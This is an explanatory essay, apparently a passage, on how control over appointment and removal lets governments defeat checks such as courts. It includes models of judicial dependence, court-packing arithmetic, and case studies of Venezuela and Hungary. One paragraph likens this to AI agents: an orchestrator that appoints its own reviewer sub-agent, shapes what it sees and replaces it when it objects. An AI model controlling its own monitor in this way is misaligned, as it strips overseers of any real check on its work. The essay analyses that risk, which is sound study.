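# Appointment and removal power as the weak point of separated powers

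## Separated powers and the question of who fills the offices

The separation of powers divides a government's work among distinct bodies, in most countries a legislature that makes the laws, an executive that carries them out and a judiciary that settles disputes under them. An encyclopedia article, *Separation of Powers*, lists three elements of the doctrine: there are three branches, each has its own functions, and nobody sits in more than one branch at a time. Most constitutions combine this with checks and balances. A body acts as a check when it can stop, reverse or expose what another body does, as a court does when it refuses to apply a law. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, in *Separation of Powers in Thought and Practice*, observes that writers often run the two ideas together. The distinction matters in practice because a government can have three branches with separate functions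 and no shared members, yet still have no working check, if one branch chose everybody in the other two.

A check needs both the legal means to resist and people willing to use them. A constitution or statute provides the legal means, but the willingness has to come from the judge, commissioner, or auditor who carries out the check. Whoever can appoint and remove these officials can defeat the check without changing its formal authority. For example, a court that never rules against the government because the government picked its judges has the same formal powers as a court that regularly rules against it.

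### Madison's rule and his exception

The classic treatment of the problem is *The Federalist*, a series of essays written to win New York voters' support for ratifying the US Constitution. Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published the essays in 1787 and 1788 under the shared pen name Publius. One objection they had to answer was that the Constitution's drafters had blended powers that ought to be separate.

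Madison (1788), in *The Federalist 47*, agreed with the objectors that gathering all legislative, executive and judicial power in the same hands was "the very definition of tyranny", whether those hands were hereditary, self-appointed or elected. But he denied that every mixture of powers leads to tyranny. The objectors relied on the French jurist Montesquieu, who had taken Britain as his model of liberty. In Britain the king could veto laws, appointed the judges and could remove them if both Houses of Parliament asked him to. Madison concluded that Montesquieu must have objected only to anyone holding the *whole* power of two branches at once, and not to one branch having a hand in another's affairs.

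By that test, letting one branch appoint another's members is tolerable, but Madison's survey of the American states suggests that he was less comfortable with it. North Carolina's constitution declared that the powers ought to be "forever separate and distinct", yet it let the legislature choose the governor and the principal officers of both other branches. Virginia's declaration was even more pointed, yet its legislature chose the governor and his council, displaced two councillors every three years at its pleasure, and filled all the principal executive and judicial offices. Madison concluded that some states had mixed the powers too much and that none had found a way of "maintaining in practice the separation delineated on paper". In his next essay, *The Federalist 48* (1788), he quoted Thomas Jefferson, a former governor of Virginia, who complained that all the powers of government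 there had ended up with the legislature. That result seems hard to avoid when the legislature fills the offices.

Madison set out his remedy in *The Federalist 51* (1788). (Hamilton also claimed to have written it, but the internal evidence favours Madison.) He argued that if written limits on power do not hold, the members of each department must defend them, and so each department needs "a will of its own". The members of one department should therefore have "as little agency as possible" in choosing the members of the others. Applied strictly, this rule would have the people choose the president, legislators and judges through unconnected channels. Madison thought this less difficult than it sounds, but he conceded that it would bring some trouble and expense and that the drafters had to allow exceptions. He also argued that if the legislature controlled the pay of the president or the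 judges, their independence in everything else would be "merely nominal".

Madison then writes his famous line, "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." An officeholder who values rank and influence has a selfish reason to defend the powers of the office, because the rank and influence come from those powers. A senator need not love liberty to resent a president who ignores the Senate. But this works only while the officeholder's prospects depend on the office. If a judge's next post, or continued hold on the present one, depends on the president, the same ambition gives the judge a reason to defer to the president. Madison therefore puts the rule about appointments first, because it protects the link between ambition and office on which the rest of his argument depends.

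Madison gave two reasons for not insisting on the rule for judges. Judges need unusual qualifications, so the first concern should be to choose them by the method that best secures those qualifications. They also hold their appointments permanently, which "must soon destroy all sense of dependence on the authority conferring them".

Madison's exception relies heavily on that second reason, which addresses only the first of two problems that can arise when a party chooses its own checker. The first is a dependence effect: the checker is grateful for the post or fears losing it, and behaves accordingly. Permanent tenure is a good answer to that. The second is a selection effect, which comes from who gets chosen. A president who picks a judge because she already takes a generous view of presidential power needs no influence over her afterwards, and life tenure will keep her views on the bench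 for decades.

### Hamilton on consent, tenure and pay

The framers relied on the Senate to check the president's choice of officers. Under the Constitution, the president nominates judges, ambassadors and other senior officers, and appoints them with the Senate's "advice and consent". Hamilton (1788) acknowledged in *The Federalist 76* that this takes little power from the president. Nobody can reach the office without the president's nomination, so whoever gets it "would be in fact his choice". If the Senate rejects one nominee, the president picks another, whom it may like no better.

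Hamilton expected the requirement of Senate consent to influence the president's choices before any vote took place. A president who knew that another body would examine each name in public would be "both ashamed and afraid" to nominate people whose only merit was a family tie, a shared home state or a willingness to do as they were told. To the objection that a president might win the Senate over by handing out offices, Hamilton replied that a few senators might yield, but hardly a majority, and that the Constitution bars sitting members of Congress from holding other federal offices. His argument depends on the Senate being a "different and independent body", but he was writing before national parties existed. When the president's own party controls the Senate and wants the same judges he does, he may have little reason to feel ashamed of his choices.

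Hamilton predicted in *The Federalist 77* (1788) that the Senate's consent "would be necessary to displace as well as to appoint" officers. But in the summer of 1789 Congress, with Madison arguing for it, accepted that the president could remove officers alone. Hamilton's essay also gives an early description of how executives can get around a check on their power without dismissing anyone. New York's governor shared the appointment power with a small council that met in private. Hamilton reported that the governor could often escape the opposition of uncooperative members by calling meetings at times when they could not easily attend.

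Hamilton was more emphatic than Madison about judges. He argued in *The Federalist 78* (1788) that the judiciary commands neither the army nor the budget and has "neither force nor will, but merely judgment". ("Will" here means the power to start something. Madison used the word for the power to decide without deferring to anyone, which Hamilton certainly wanted judges to have.) So weak a branch threatens nobody by itself, he thought, but it becomes dangerous when it depends on one of the other two "notwithstanding a nominal and apparent separation". His remedy was tenure "during good behaviour", in effect for life. He wrote that temporary commissions would be fatal to judges' independence no matter who granted them. Judges would try to please the president or the legislature if either branch alone granted the commissions, avoid offending either if both had a say, and court popularity if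 the people chose.

Hamilton's argument that limited terms threaten judicial independence looks too strong. Many countries now limit the terms of their highest judges, and the legal scholar Mila Versteeg (2026), in *Judicial Independence and Court-Curbing*, does not treat such limits as a loss of independence. Hamilton's reasoning is most persuasive for renewable terms, since a judge who cannot be reappointed has much less to gain by pleasing the appointer.

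The framers protected judges' pay as well as their tenure. Hamilton wrote in *The Federalist 79* (1788) that whoever controls a man's livelihood generally has "a power over his will." *Proposals to Modify Supreme Court Justices' Tenure*, a Congressional Research Service report, notes that the Declaration of Independence complained that the king had made judges dependent on him. The framers therefore barred Congress from lowering a judge's salary while the judge serves, though Congress can still reward judges with raises.

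Hamilton also defended leaving impeachment, in which the House of Representatives accuses and the Senate tries, as the only way to remove a judge. Critics wanted a way to remove judges who had become unfit. He replied that nobody can measure where ability ends, and that trying to do so would more often serve personal and party enmities than justice or the public good. He disliked New York's rule that judges must retire at sixty, chiefly because he thought most people who live past that age still have their judgment.

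The Constitution departs from Madison's rule, since the president and the Senate choose every Supreme Court justice. As the legislative attorney Joanna Lampe (2023) explains in *Congressional Control over the Supreme Court*, Congress also decides by ordinary legislation how many justices there are, because the Constitution gives no number. Congress changed the size of the Court in 1801 and repealed the change in 1802, after control of Congress had shifted. It has never removed a justice through impeachment. Individual justices therefore face very little risk of removal, but whoever controls both the presidency and Congress can change the Court's composition.

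### Holding an office and losing it

Appointment power is the power to decide who holds an office. It includes nominating, confirming and swearing in, because anyone who can withhold one of those steps can keep the chosen person out of office. Tenure is how long and how securely an official holds office, and removal power is the power to end that tenure early. Under removal at will, the person with that power need not give or prove any reason. For-cause protection allows dismissal only for listed faults.

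Until 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, was a standard example of an independent agency, a federal body whose leaders are protected by statute from dismissal at will. By statute its five commissioners served seven-year terms, and the president could dismiss them only "for inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump dismissed two of them, citing only a conflict with his administration's priorities and none of those faults. In June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld his power to do so in *Trump v. Slaughter* and struck down the protection.

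Secure tenure protects officials from the current government they check, but it also keeps in office people chosen by a government that has since been defeated. When a party uses long or protected terms to keep its appointees in office after it loses power, this is called entrenchment.

Writers sometimes use "court packing" and "capture" as if they meant the same thing. Court packing is an irregular, politically driven change in a court's membership that creates a new majority or limits the old one. Capture is a condition in which a checking body no longer acts against the party it is meant to check. Either can exist without the other. In 2016 the legislatures of Arizona and Georgia enlarged their supreme courts, Arizona's from five seats to seven and Georgia's from seven to nine. Republican majorities cited growing caseloads; Democrats called it packing, and Versteeg agrees with them. The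 added seats alone don't show whether those courts then stopped ruling against their governors. A government may also capture a court without packing it, by filling ordinary vacancies with loyal people through regular procedures over ten or fifteen years.

That raises a difficulty, since politicians choose judges almost everywhere. Hans Kelsen, the Austrian jurist widely regarded as the architect of the specialised constitutional court, thought that a court able to annul statutes acts as a kind of negative legislature. He therefore proposed political selection and limited terms to keep it from drifting too far from the elected branches. On this view, some political influence over membership is healthy. Versteeg's test of independence is whether a court can constrain politicians when it matters most without suffering retaliation, and she suggests applying it to one country over time. The warning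 sign is a change that weakens a court soon after it has ruled against the majority. The test is sensible, though it will detect sudden packing more easily than slow capture.

### Other ways to weaken a check

A government can weaken a court without replacing its judges. It can cut the court's jurisdiction, the range of cases it may hear. Lampe recounts that Congress did this after the Civil War to stop the Supreme Court from reviewing some of its Reconstruction policies. Scholars still dispute how far the Constitution lets Congress go, according to the Congressional Research Service. After 2010, Hungary's government removed many fiscal matters from its Constitutional Court's jurisdiction and ended citizens' right to bring cases that did not affect them personally. A government can also cut a court's funding. North Carolina's legislators halved their chief justice's administrative budget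 in a year of overall surplus, and the US Supreme Court relies on Congress for nearly all of its annual budget, which SCOTUSblog puts at close to $153 million. Some governments ignore a court's rulings or close the court. Poland's government refused to publish some of its Constitutional Tribunal's decisions, and Boris Yeltsin shut down the Russian court in 1993. Versteeg argues that courts have little defence because only the state can enforce a constitutional judgment against the state.

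Reducing a court's jurisdiction or defying its rulings leaves judges on the bench who disagree with the government, or at least makes the conflict obvious to the public. A court with reduced jurisdiction still rules on the cases it keeps, and a government that defies a respected court may lose votes at the next election.

A government that controls who sits on a court can leave intact its jurisdiction, its budget and the force of its judgments, and it has no need to defy rulings that now go its way. Control over membership also reaches disputes that nobody has yet foreseen, because a new majority votes in every later case, whereas a law that cuts jurisdiction covers only the subjects its drafters thought to list. The government benefits from whatever prestige the court has left. Versteeg points to research on regimes in which courts that could review laws but lacked independence helped autocratic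 rulers. The method does require enough seats to carry a vote, which can take time, and appointees sometimes disappoint the people who chose them. This may be why governments tend to combine methods. Hungary's government changed the nomination rules, added seats and cut jurisdiction.

Madison thought that the policy of setting one office to watch another ran through "all the subordinate distributions of power", private as well as public, and software developers now build similar arrangements with AI agents. An AI agent is a program built on a language model, the type of system behind chatbots, that uses tools to pursue a goal, for example by editing files, running code or sending messages. An orchestrator is an agent that launches other agents, called sub-agents, and gives them tasks. Developers can assign a sub-agent to review work before it takes effect, including the orchestrator's own.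 Unless the developer prevents it, the orchestrator may write the reviewer's instructions, decide what it sees and, if it objects, shut it down and launch another. The orchestrator then appoints its own reviewer, sets the terms of the office and can remove the reviewer at will. How much of Madison's remedy carries over is uncertain, since he relied on officeholders with ambitions of their own and on judges who keep their posts even if they lose the favour of whoever appointed them, and a sub-agent that runs for a single task may have neither ambitions nor secure tenure.

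## Selection, dependence and the number of seats needed for control

A small model helps to separate the selection effect from the dependence effect. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose a judge has to decide a case against the president who chose her. Let d be the value she places on doing her duty in that case, V the value to her of keeping her post, and p the chance that ruling against the president will cost her the post. She rules against him when

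d > p × V

If V is 10 and d is 2, she will rule against the president as long as p, the chance of losing her post, stays below one in five. If he can dismiss her at will and p rises to one half, her expected loss is 5, which is greater than d, so she gives way even though her opinion of his case hasn't improved. This is the dependence effect. If the president had instead chosen a judge who sees nothing wrong with what he did, d would be 0 and that judge would side with him even if p were 0. This is the selection effect.

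An appointer can use removal power to raise p and the choice of members to lower d. Life tenure sets p to zero but does not change the d of the people chosen. A judge will then act on any positive d, so an appointer who cannot dismiss judges has to find people with no wish at all to rule against him. An appointer who can dismiss them has an easier task, because the threat of dismissal will restrain even appointees with a fairly strong sense of duty.

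This may be part of the reason American presidents, who appoint Supreme Court justices for life, care so much about a nominee's views. In *Written Testimony* to a presidential commission on the Court, the political scientist Maya Sen (2021) noted that some justices drift away from their initial preferences. She also cited news reports of candidates who had to withdraw because their future votes on important issues looked too uncertain.

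The effect of V depends on what leads to dismissal. *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974) models a government that sets its enforcers' wages to deter corruption. A well-paid inspector who expects to lose the job for taking a bribe has a good reason to stay honest. But a high salary makes a judge more timid if she expects to lose the job for ruling against the government. High pay therefore supports independence only when the party being checked has no say over dismissal.

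Fear of dismissal does not always lead judges to favour the government of the day. Helmke (2002), in *The Logic of Strategic Defection*, studied more than 7,500 decisions in Argentina, where judges had little job security, and argued that such judges turn against a government once it begins to lose power. In the model, the relevant p is then the chance that the next government will dismiss the judge, and ruling for the outgoing government raises it.

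Selection and dependence can produce identical rulings, so a run of judgments for the government does not show which is at work. The distinction matters because a better appointment procedure does little for a judge who can be dismissed at short notice. Researchers can separate the two effects with enough data. *Turnover and Accountability of Appointed and Elected Judges* (Lim 2008) uses sentencing and re-election records to estimate American state judges' own preferences separately from their concern about keeping their seats.

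### Expanding, emptying and swapping

Most important courts decide by majority, so an executive that wants to control one needs to know how many members it has to change. *Comparative court-packing* (Kosař and Šipulová, 2023) collects cases from around the world and is the source of the definition of court packing used so far, which requires the change to be irregular.

"Irregular" means contrary to established constitutional norms, including unwritten ones. When Justice Anthony Kennedy resigned from the US Supreme Court and President Trump replaced him with Brett Kavanaugh, the Court's balance shifted, but this was not court-packing. Amy Coney Barrett's quick appointment after Ruth Bader Ginsburg's death in 2020 is harder to classify. Kosař and Šipulová think the answer depends on whether a convention already existed that the Senate does not confirm justices in a presidential election year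 without support from both parties. They do not count the creation of new courts as court-packing, or slow growth that no single government can exploit. For example, the Czech Supreme Administrative Court grew from 13 judges to 33 between 2003 and 2020, but several presidents and justice ministers shared the appointments and the court's own chief justice had to consent.

This definition doesn't depend on intentions or on what the new judges go on to do, so a court is packed even if the appointees later defy the politician who put them there. That makes it possible to identify packing on the day it happens, but it also means counting some reforms whose sponsors had other aims. In *Court-Unpacking*, Kosař and Šipulová compare their definition with narrower ones. The American legal scholar Joshua Braver counts only changes to a court's size, up or down, made primarily to alter its ideological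 composition. Benjamin Holgado and Raúl Sánchez-Urribarri count only the addition of judges for a clear political purpose. The broad definition is more useful for studying control of a court, since a government that dismisses three judges and replaces them may gain as much as one that adds six.

Kosař and Šipulová sort the techniques into three strategies. Expanding adds judges to the court. Emptying reduces the number who sit, either by a law that shrinks the court or by temporary measures, such as refusing to fill a vacant seat or keeping a judge off cases. Swapping replaces sitting judges without changing the size of the court. It covers by far the most techniques, including lower retirement ages, impeachment, prosecution, and violence. The Bolivian president Melgarejo withheld the salaries of his Supreme Court until everyone except the chief justice resigned. Swapping can also be friendly.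 In 1965 Arthur Goldberg left the US Supreme Court to become ambassador to the United Nations, which let President Johnson appoint his close friend Abe Fortas to the seat. Life tenure does not protect against such an offer, and Kosař and Šipulová think the only safeguard is the integrity of the judge who receives it.

### Counting the seats

Suppose a court has n members, f of them loyal to the executive and the rest hostile, and decides every case by simple majority. The hostile members outnumber the loyal ones by (n − f) − f = n − 2f. To control the court, the executive has to shift the balance in its favour by more than that number.

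Each loyal judge it adds cuts the lead by one, and so does each hostile judge it gets rid of without a replacement. The executive must therefore add more than n − 2f seats, or empty more than n − 2f hostile ones. A swap cuts the lead by two, because the hostile side loses a vote and the loyal side gains one, so the executive must swap more than (n − 2f)/2. If a court of 15 has 5 loyal members, the hostile lead is 5:

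| Strategy | Seats the executive must change | With n = 15 and f = 5 | Resulting court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanding | more than n − 2f | add 6 | 11 loyal out of 21 |
| Emptying | more than n − 2f | empty 6 | 5 loyal out of 9 |
| Swapping | more than (n − 2f)/2 | swap 3 | 8 loyal out of 15 |

Actual plans fit this arithmetic reasonably well. In 2021, three of the nine US Supreme Court justices were Democratic appointees. Sen reasoned that Democrats would want four more seats, which would give them a seven-to-six majority, and a bill before Congress that year proposed four. When President Carlos Menem enlarged Argentina's Supreme Court from five to nine in 1990, his four appointees were one short of a majority, so he also needed at least one of the sitting judges. Argentines came to call the resulting majority the "automatic Menemist majority".

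Emptying adds no loyal members, a limitation the table does not show. An executive that starts with none therefore cannot win a majority this way, however many judges it removes.

Swapping judges requires the fewest seats, but somebody has to leave, and a government without removal power has to intimidate judges into leaving or pay them to go. Expanding the court requires twice as many seats but removes nobody. Kosař and Šipulová find that expansion is the most common strategy in both democracies and dictatorships, and they suggest that this is because it looks compatible with the rule of law. Shrinking a court by statute is rare. It openly interferes with judges' independence and can leave a backlog of cases, and nearly all the examples they found reversed an earlier expansion.

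An opponent can also copy the method after the next election, which ought to deter politicians from using it. In *The Endgame of Court-Packing*, Chilton, Epps and colleagues simulated a US Supreme Court that gains four seats at once, after which later presidents each add just enough seats for a majority. The median result was 23 justices within 50 years and 39 within 100. The growth is gradual partly because overturning a bare majority takes few new seats. If an expansion leaves a majority of seven to six, the other party needs only two more seats to take control.

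The Court's gradual growth is a weak deterrent to beginning such a cycle. In a 2023 version of the paper, the same four scholars (Rozema, Epps and colleagues 2023) found that a party that starts with a minority of seats would meaningfully increase its share of years in control by beginning one, especially early on. They also found that the Court would expand only modestly within the likely time horizons of the politicians who begin the cycle, so it would mostly reach an absurd size under their successors.

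### How staggered terms slow control

An executive that follows the rules has to wait for vacancies before it can appoint a majority. If 15 members serve fixed nine-year terms that end at even intervals, one seat falls vacant every 0.6 years, and filling the eight seats needed for a majority takes 4.8 years. With twelve-year terms, a seat falls vacant every 0.8 years and a majority takes 6.4 years.

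Under nine-year terms, an executive starting with no loyal members needs 4.8 years to appoint eight, which is close to the longest wait it would face if it could fill every vacancy. If it already has five loyal members, it needs three more, and the wait depends on whose terms end first. It could be as short as 1.8 years if the first three members to leave are all hostile. It is the full 4.8 years if the five loyal members leave first, because the executive's first five appointments then only replace them.

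A government elected for four years would therefore fill six or seven of the 15 seats under nine-year terms, just short of a majority, and would have to win again to fill the rest. This margin looks sensible but thin, since a government with a five-year mandate would fill a majority. Sen gives similar figures for a nine-seat court whose vacancies come at regular intervals. In each four-year term, a president would make four appointments if justices served nine years, three if they served 12, two if 18 and one if 36. With 18-year terms, even a two-term president would appoint only four of the nine justices.

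Under life tenure, vacancies follow no schedule, so control can come very quickly or hardly at all. Congress defeated Franklin Roosevelt's 1937 plan to add up to six justices, but deaths and retirements had let him nominate seven of the nine by the end of 1941. Justices can also influence which party fills their seats by choosing when to retire. According to Sen, 59% of the justices who retired after 1937 did so under a president of their own party. She also reports that presidents of a single party had appointed six or more of the nine sitting justices in 50 of the 84 years from 1937 to 2020. In the simulations she cites, 18-year terms usually made such lopsided courts less common.

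Fixed terms have a drawback in the d > p × V model, because a judge who must leave at 60 may start thinking about her next employer. Sen cites an estimate that 42% of departures under term limits would involve a justice from a bare five-vote party majority, whose vote could therefore have decided cases. She regards this as a strong upper bound on the risk, since many cases don't divide the Court by party. She suggests barring departing justices from jobs with companies or government bodies that have recently litigated before them.

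Staggered terms do not slow an executive that can remove members. A court that would otherwise take 4.8 years to turn over can come under new control in days or less. In May 2021, El Salvador's newly elected legislature removed five justices from the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber on its first day in office. Staggering also doesn't help if a legislature can add seats, because the new seats are vacant immediately. Staggered terms slow a government only if it cannot change the number of seats or the length of terms by itself.

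### Control with fewer seats

Some courts need more than a simple majority to strike down a law, so a minority of their judges can protect the government. Kosař and Šipulová imagine a government that has five friendly judges on a court of 13, adds two seats and ends up with seven of 15, still short of a majority. But suppose that annulling a statute takes three-fifths of the judges. The eight hostile judges would have enough votes to annul it on the court of 13, but on the court of 15 they would need nine.

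In the example of 15 members with 5 loyal ones, a two-thirds rule for annulments would require ten votes, the number the hostile side has. The executive could then block every annulment by adding, emptying or swapping a single seat, instead of adding or emptying six or swapping three. If it could get a three-quarters rule adopted, which would require 12 votes, it would not have to change the membership at all. But a blocking minority is less useful than a majority, because it can save the government's laws but can't produce rulings against the government's opponents.

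Many courts divide their cases among chambers, and the inequalities then apply to the chamber that matters. An executive that cares mostly about elections needs to control only the chamber that hears election disputes. If that chamber has five members and one is loyal, two swaps are enough, even if the full court has 30 hostile judges. If a friendly court president decides which judges sit in which chamber, the swaps might require no new appointments. Kosař and Šipulová mention chambers for elections, constitutional questions and the discipline of judges among the usual targets.

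Finally, an executive may be content with a court that cannot act. Most bodies have a quorum, the number of members who must take part for a decision to be valid. If a court of 15 has a quorum of ten, six vacancies are enough to stop it. An executive that controls a necessary step in appointments can leave seats empty by refusing to take that step, so it needs no loyal members and doesn't have to dismiss anyone. With evenly staggered nine-year terms, the sixth vacancy arrives within 3.6 years. Czech president Václav Klaus severely restricted the work of the Constitutional Court between 2003 and 2005 by not nominating judges, although Kosař and Šipulová accept that calling this court packing is contentious.

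If members stayed on until their successors took office, expired terms would not leave a body without a quorum, but a government could keep a friendly member past the end of her term by never replacing her. Leaving a body without a quorum helps an executive only if the executive can act without the body's approval, so a president who needs a commission to authorise spending gains nothing from it.

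### Members who are neither loyal nor hostile

Few judges are certain votes for or against the executive, although the seat count treats them all that way. Suppose that each of eight loyal judges on a court of 15 sides with the government nine times out of ten, independently of the others, and that the remaining seven always oppose it. The government then wins only if all eight side with it, which happens about 43% of the time (0.9 to the eighth power). With ten such judges and five opponents, it wins about 93% of the time. An executive that wants dependable control of a court this size therefore needs perhaps two or three seats more than the minimum.

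The model can also err in the other direction. After the executive forces out three judges, those who remain may well revise their estimate of p. Some judges classed as hostile in the model will then start to vote with the government, so the executive will gain more than three votes from three removals. Adding seats gives the sitting judges much less reason to be afraid, since it leaves them in office.

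A judge's d also varies from case to case. A judge chosen for her views on taxation may have no special sympathy for the government when it closes a newspaper, and the executive cannot test a nominee on disputes that have not yet arisen. A single number f is therefore a rough average over the cases the executive cares about.

An executive that controls eight of 15 seats can prevent the court from stopping or reversing its acts, but the other seven members can still expose those acts by publishing dissents. Kosař and Šipulová remark that replacing even a lone dissenter may effectively silence the opposition. A government therefore has a reason to keep replacing judges after it has a majority.

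## Adding seats to a court: Venezuela and Hungary

To enlarge a court, a government has to win one vote to create the seats and usually another to fill them, and it may have enough support for only one. Venezuela's government had a thin legislative majority in 2004, so it lowered the number of votes needed to elect a justice. Hungary's government won two-thirds of parliament in 2010, enough to elect judges by itself, and changed the rule on who could nominate them. Franklin Roosevelt's plan to add seats to the US Supreme Court failed in 1937, although his party held about three-quarters of the Senate.

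### Venezuela's law of 2004

Hugo Chávez became president of Venezuela in 1999. That year, a constituent assembly in which his movement held 123 of the 131 seats wrote a new constitution. The constitution created a Supreme Tribunal of Justice with 20 seats, five in a constitutional chamber and three in each of five other chambers. Justices serve a single 12-year term. The National Assembly, Venezuela's legislature, can remove a justice only by a two-thirds vote, after the attorney general, the ombudsman and the comptroller general have found a serious offence.

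The legal scholar Sobreira notes in *How Courts Die* that Chávez's allies had appointed the entire tribunal. Some justices disappointed him anyway. In August 2002 the tribunal found too little evidence to prosecute four senior officers accused of taking part in a coup against him that April. In March 2004 its electoral chamber restored 876,017 signatures that the electoral authority had struck from a petition for a referendum on removing him from office. A week later the constitutional chamber, where his allies had a majority, overruled the electoral chamber.

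Human Rights Watch's *The Courts* reports that Venezuelan lawyers by then assumed the 20 justices were evenly split between Chávez's allies and his opponents. This was an impression of the justices' loyalties, not a count of their votes, though Iris Varela, a leading government legislator, also spoke of ten justices who had backed the coup.

The Assembly passed a new law on the tribunal in May 2004, and Chávez signed it the next day. The law added two justices to each chamber, 12 in all. If a candidate failed to get two-thirds of the Assembly in three votes, a simple majority could elect that candidate on the fourth. The law also let a simple majority annul the appointment of a justice who had given false information to get the post, or whose "public attitude" harmed the prestige of the tribunal or the working of the judiciary. The constitution still required a two-thirds vote to remove a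 justice, but the Assembly could now avoid that vote by annulling the appointment.

The governing coalition did not have a two-thirds majority in the Assembly for the law itself. Human Rights Watch's *Separation of Powers Under Assault*, written that year, argues that the constitution required a two-thirds vote to change a law of this kind. It adds that the majority merged articles to avoid debating each one and altered the text after the vote. The constitutional rule for electing justices was less clear. Venezuelan jurists disagreed about whether a two-thirds vote was required, but most agreed that nominees had generally received one. The fourth-vote rule therefore broke at least an established practice, which makes the change irregular under the definition of court packing used here.

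### Why every chamber got two seats

The government had 10 loyal justices out of 20, so n − 2f was zero and one more loyal justice would have given it a majority of the full tribunal. It added 12, probably because of the electoral chamber, which would hear any dispute about the referendum. Only one of that chamber's three members was loyal, so n − 2f was 1 there. The government therefore had to add more than one seat to the chamber to gain a majority, and the law added two.

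The electoral chamber also had the fewest cases, so a law enlarging it alone would have been hard to justify. Human Rights Watch suggested at the time that this might be why the government insisted on enlarging all six chambers.

In June 2004 the Assembly used the law to annul the appointment of Franklin Arrieche, who had written the coup ruling. In July Alberto Martini and Rafael Hernández, the two electoral justices who had backed the signatures, retired rather than face indefinite suspension under another of the law's provisions. The electoral chamber had therefore lost both justices who had sided against the government by the time Chávez won the referendum on 15 August, when all 12 new seats were still empty.

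The Assembly filled the new seats in December, together with five vacancies that included the seats of Arrieche, Martini and Hernández. It also elected 32 substitutes, who stand in for absent justices, for a total of 49 appointments in one day. "This time we will not score own goals," said Pedro Carreño, a government legislator, shortly before the names came out. He presumably meant the justices of 2000, whom the same movement had selected with less care.

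If all 17 new justices were loyal, the balance moved from 10–10 to somewhere between 25–7 and 27–5, depending on which side had held the other two vacant seats. The government gained control of the full tribunal that month, about seven months after the law passed, and could keep its majority even if several justices defected.

The majority also gained the power to appoint and dismiss all lower-court judges in Venezuela, through a commission of six justices. Luis Velázquez Alvaray, who had sponsored the 2004 law as a legislator, took one of the new seats and became the commission's president. Under him, the commission removed 400 lower-court judges. It could do so quickly because about 80% of the country's judges held provisional or temporary posts. Several jurists had challenged the 2004 law, but after three years the enlarged tribunal dismissed their petitions on procedural grounds. Three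 justices in the new seats had refused to recuse themselves from the case.

### Filling seats after losing an election

The terms of the justices elected in December 2004 were due to end in December 2016. On 6 December 2015 the opposition won 112 of the Assembly's 167 seats, just over two-thirds, and was to take its seats on 5 January 2016. It could therefore expect to choose the justices' successors.

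Thirteen justices had meanwhile retired early. The outgoing Assembly met in extra sessions and on 23 December elected 13 justices and 21 substitutes for new 12-year terms. The governing party was well short of two-thirds, so it relied on the fourth-vote procedure that its predecessors had introduced in 2004. The Venezuelan news site Runrun.es, in *En la AN repiten la fórmula para escoger a magistrados del TSJ* (2026), cites these appointments as an example of the irregularities that critics have complained about in the selection of justices over two decades.

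The government already dominated the tribunal, so the appointments gave it no new control, but they kept the opposition from filling those seats. With 13 loyal justices out of 32, the opposition would still have been in the minority, but it could have gained a majority by adding seven seats. With none, it would have had to add 33 seats or replace 17 justices. A week later the electoral chamber suspended several of the newly elected deputies, so the opposition lost its two-thirds majority and with it any lawful way to remove justices by impeachment.

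### The tribunal in late 2026

In 2022 the Assembly, again controlled by the governing party, cut the tribunal to its original 20 seats. It reversed that change in 2026, after US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, Chávez's successor, in January and his vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president. In early May ten justices retired or resigned, and substitutes took their places. El País's *El Supremo de Venezuela se reorganiza con suplentes* (2026) describes the departures as a way to end the influence of Maduro and his wife, Cilia Flores, over the courts, and reports speculation that the replacements would be closer than ever to Rodríguez.

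On 12 May the Assembly enlarged the tribunal to 32 seats again, adding two to each chamber, as in 2004. According to ABC Color's *El Parlamento de Venezuela abre convocatoria para postulaciones a magistrados del Supremo* (2026), 12 sitting justices were to stay while the Assembly elected eight replacements and 12 additional justices. The newly elected justices would have held 20 of the 32 seats at once.

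That round was annulled. The United States pressed for talks between the government's legislators and former opposition deputies, which took place in August. After them, in September, the Assembly passed another law that orders the renewal of every seat. A nominations committee now draws up the first list of candidates. It has 12 members from outside the Assembly and 11 legislators, eight of them from the governing side, as Independent en Español's *Asamblea Nacional de Venezuela juramenta a miembros de comité de selección* reports. The outsiders have a majority of one if they vote together.

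By early December the committee was interviewing candidates from among 1,343 applicants for the tribunal and two other judicial posts. It expected to finish its list around 17 December, according to The Rio Times' *Venezuela Court Shortlist Due Near 17 Dec* (2026). The attorney general, the ombudsman and the comptroller general then make a second selection, and the Assembly elects the justices.

Electing a justice takes two-thirds of the Assembly, which the governing bloc holds without opposition votes, according to Infobae's *El Parlamento venezolano abrió el proceso para renovar magistrados del Tribunal Supremo* (2026). The same bloc had elected the attorney general and the ombudsman earlier in the year. The committee's outside members may keep a partisan candidate off the first list, but they cannot get an independent one elected. Eleven Venezuelan organisations warned in a joint statement,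 reported in Caraota Digital's *Concluye el proceso de postulaciones para renovar el Tribunal Supremo de Justicia*, that resigning from a party after applying does not show that a candidate is independent.

### Hungary from 2010 to 2013

Parliament elected the 11 judges of Hungary's Constitutional Court by a two-thirds vote for nine-year terms, renewable once. Each candidate first needed the support of a committee on which every party in parliament had one member. These rules made it hard to choose judges without agreement between rival parties, and they slowed appointments. Hungary set up the court in 1989, and *Constitutional Court Regression in Post-Democratic Transition* (Rishan, 2024) reports that it took about seven years to fill all 11 seats.

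In the April 2010 election, Viktor Orbán's party Fidesz and its ally, the Christian Democrats, won 263 of 386 seats with a little over half of the vote. This was five more seats than they needed for a two-thirds majority, so they had enough votes to elect judges and amend the constitution alone. But they had only two votes on the committee that nominated judges, which had one member from each of the five parties in parliament. That summer they amended the constitution so that each party's share of the committee matched its share of seats. Electing a judge still required a two-thirds vote, but the two parties no longer had to negotiate with the opposition.

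The government also repealed a rule that required four-fifths of parliament to agree on the procedure for drafting a new constitution. Parliament had added the rule in 1995 to protect smaller parties, but a two-thirds vote was enough to repeal it.

In 2011 Hungary's parliament enlarged the Constitutional Court from 11 seats to 15 and elected the new judges for 12 years. It also gave itself the power to choose the court's president, whom the judges had previously elected from among themselves. The table shows how many of the judges parliament chose before and after the 2010 election.

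| Date | What changed | Chosen after the election | Chosen before it | Lead of the earlier judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early July 2010 | Two of the 11 seats are vacant | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Late July 2010 | Parliament fills both vacancies | 2 | 9 | 7 |
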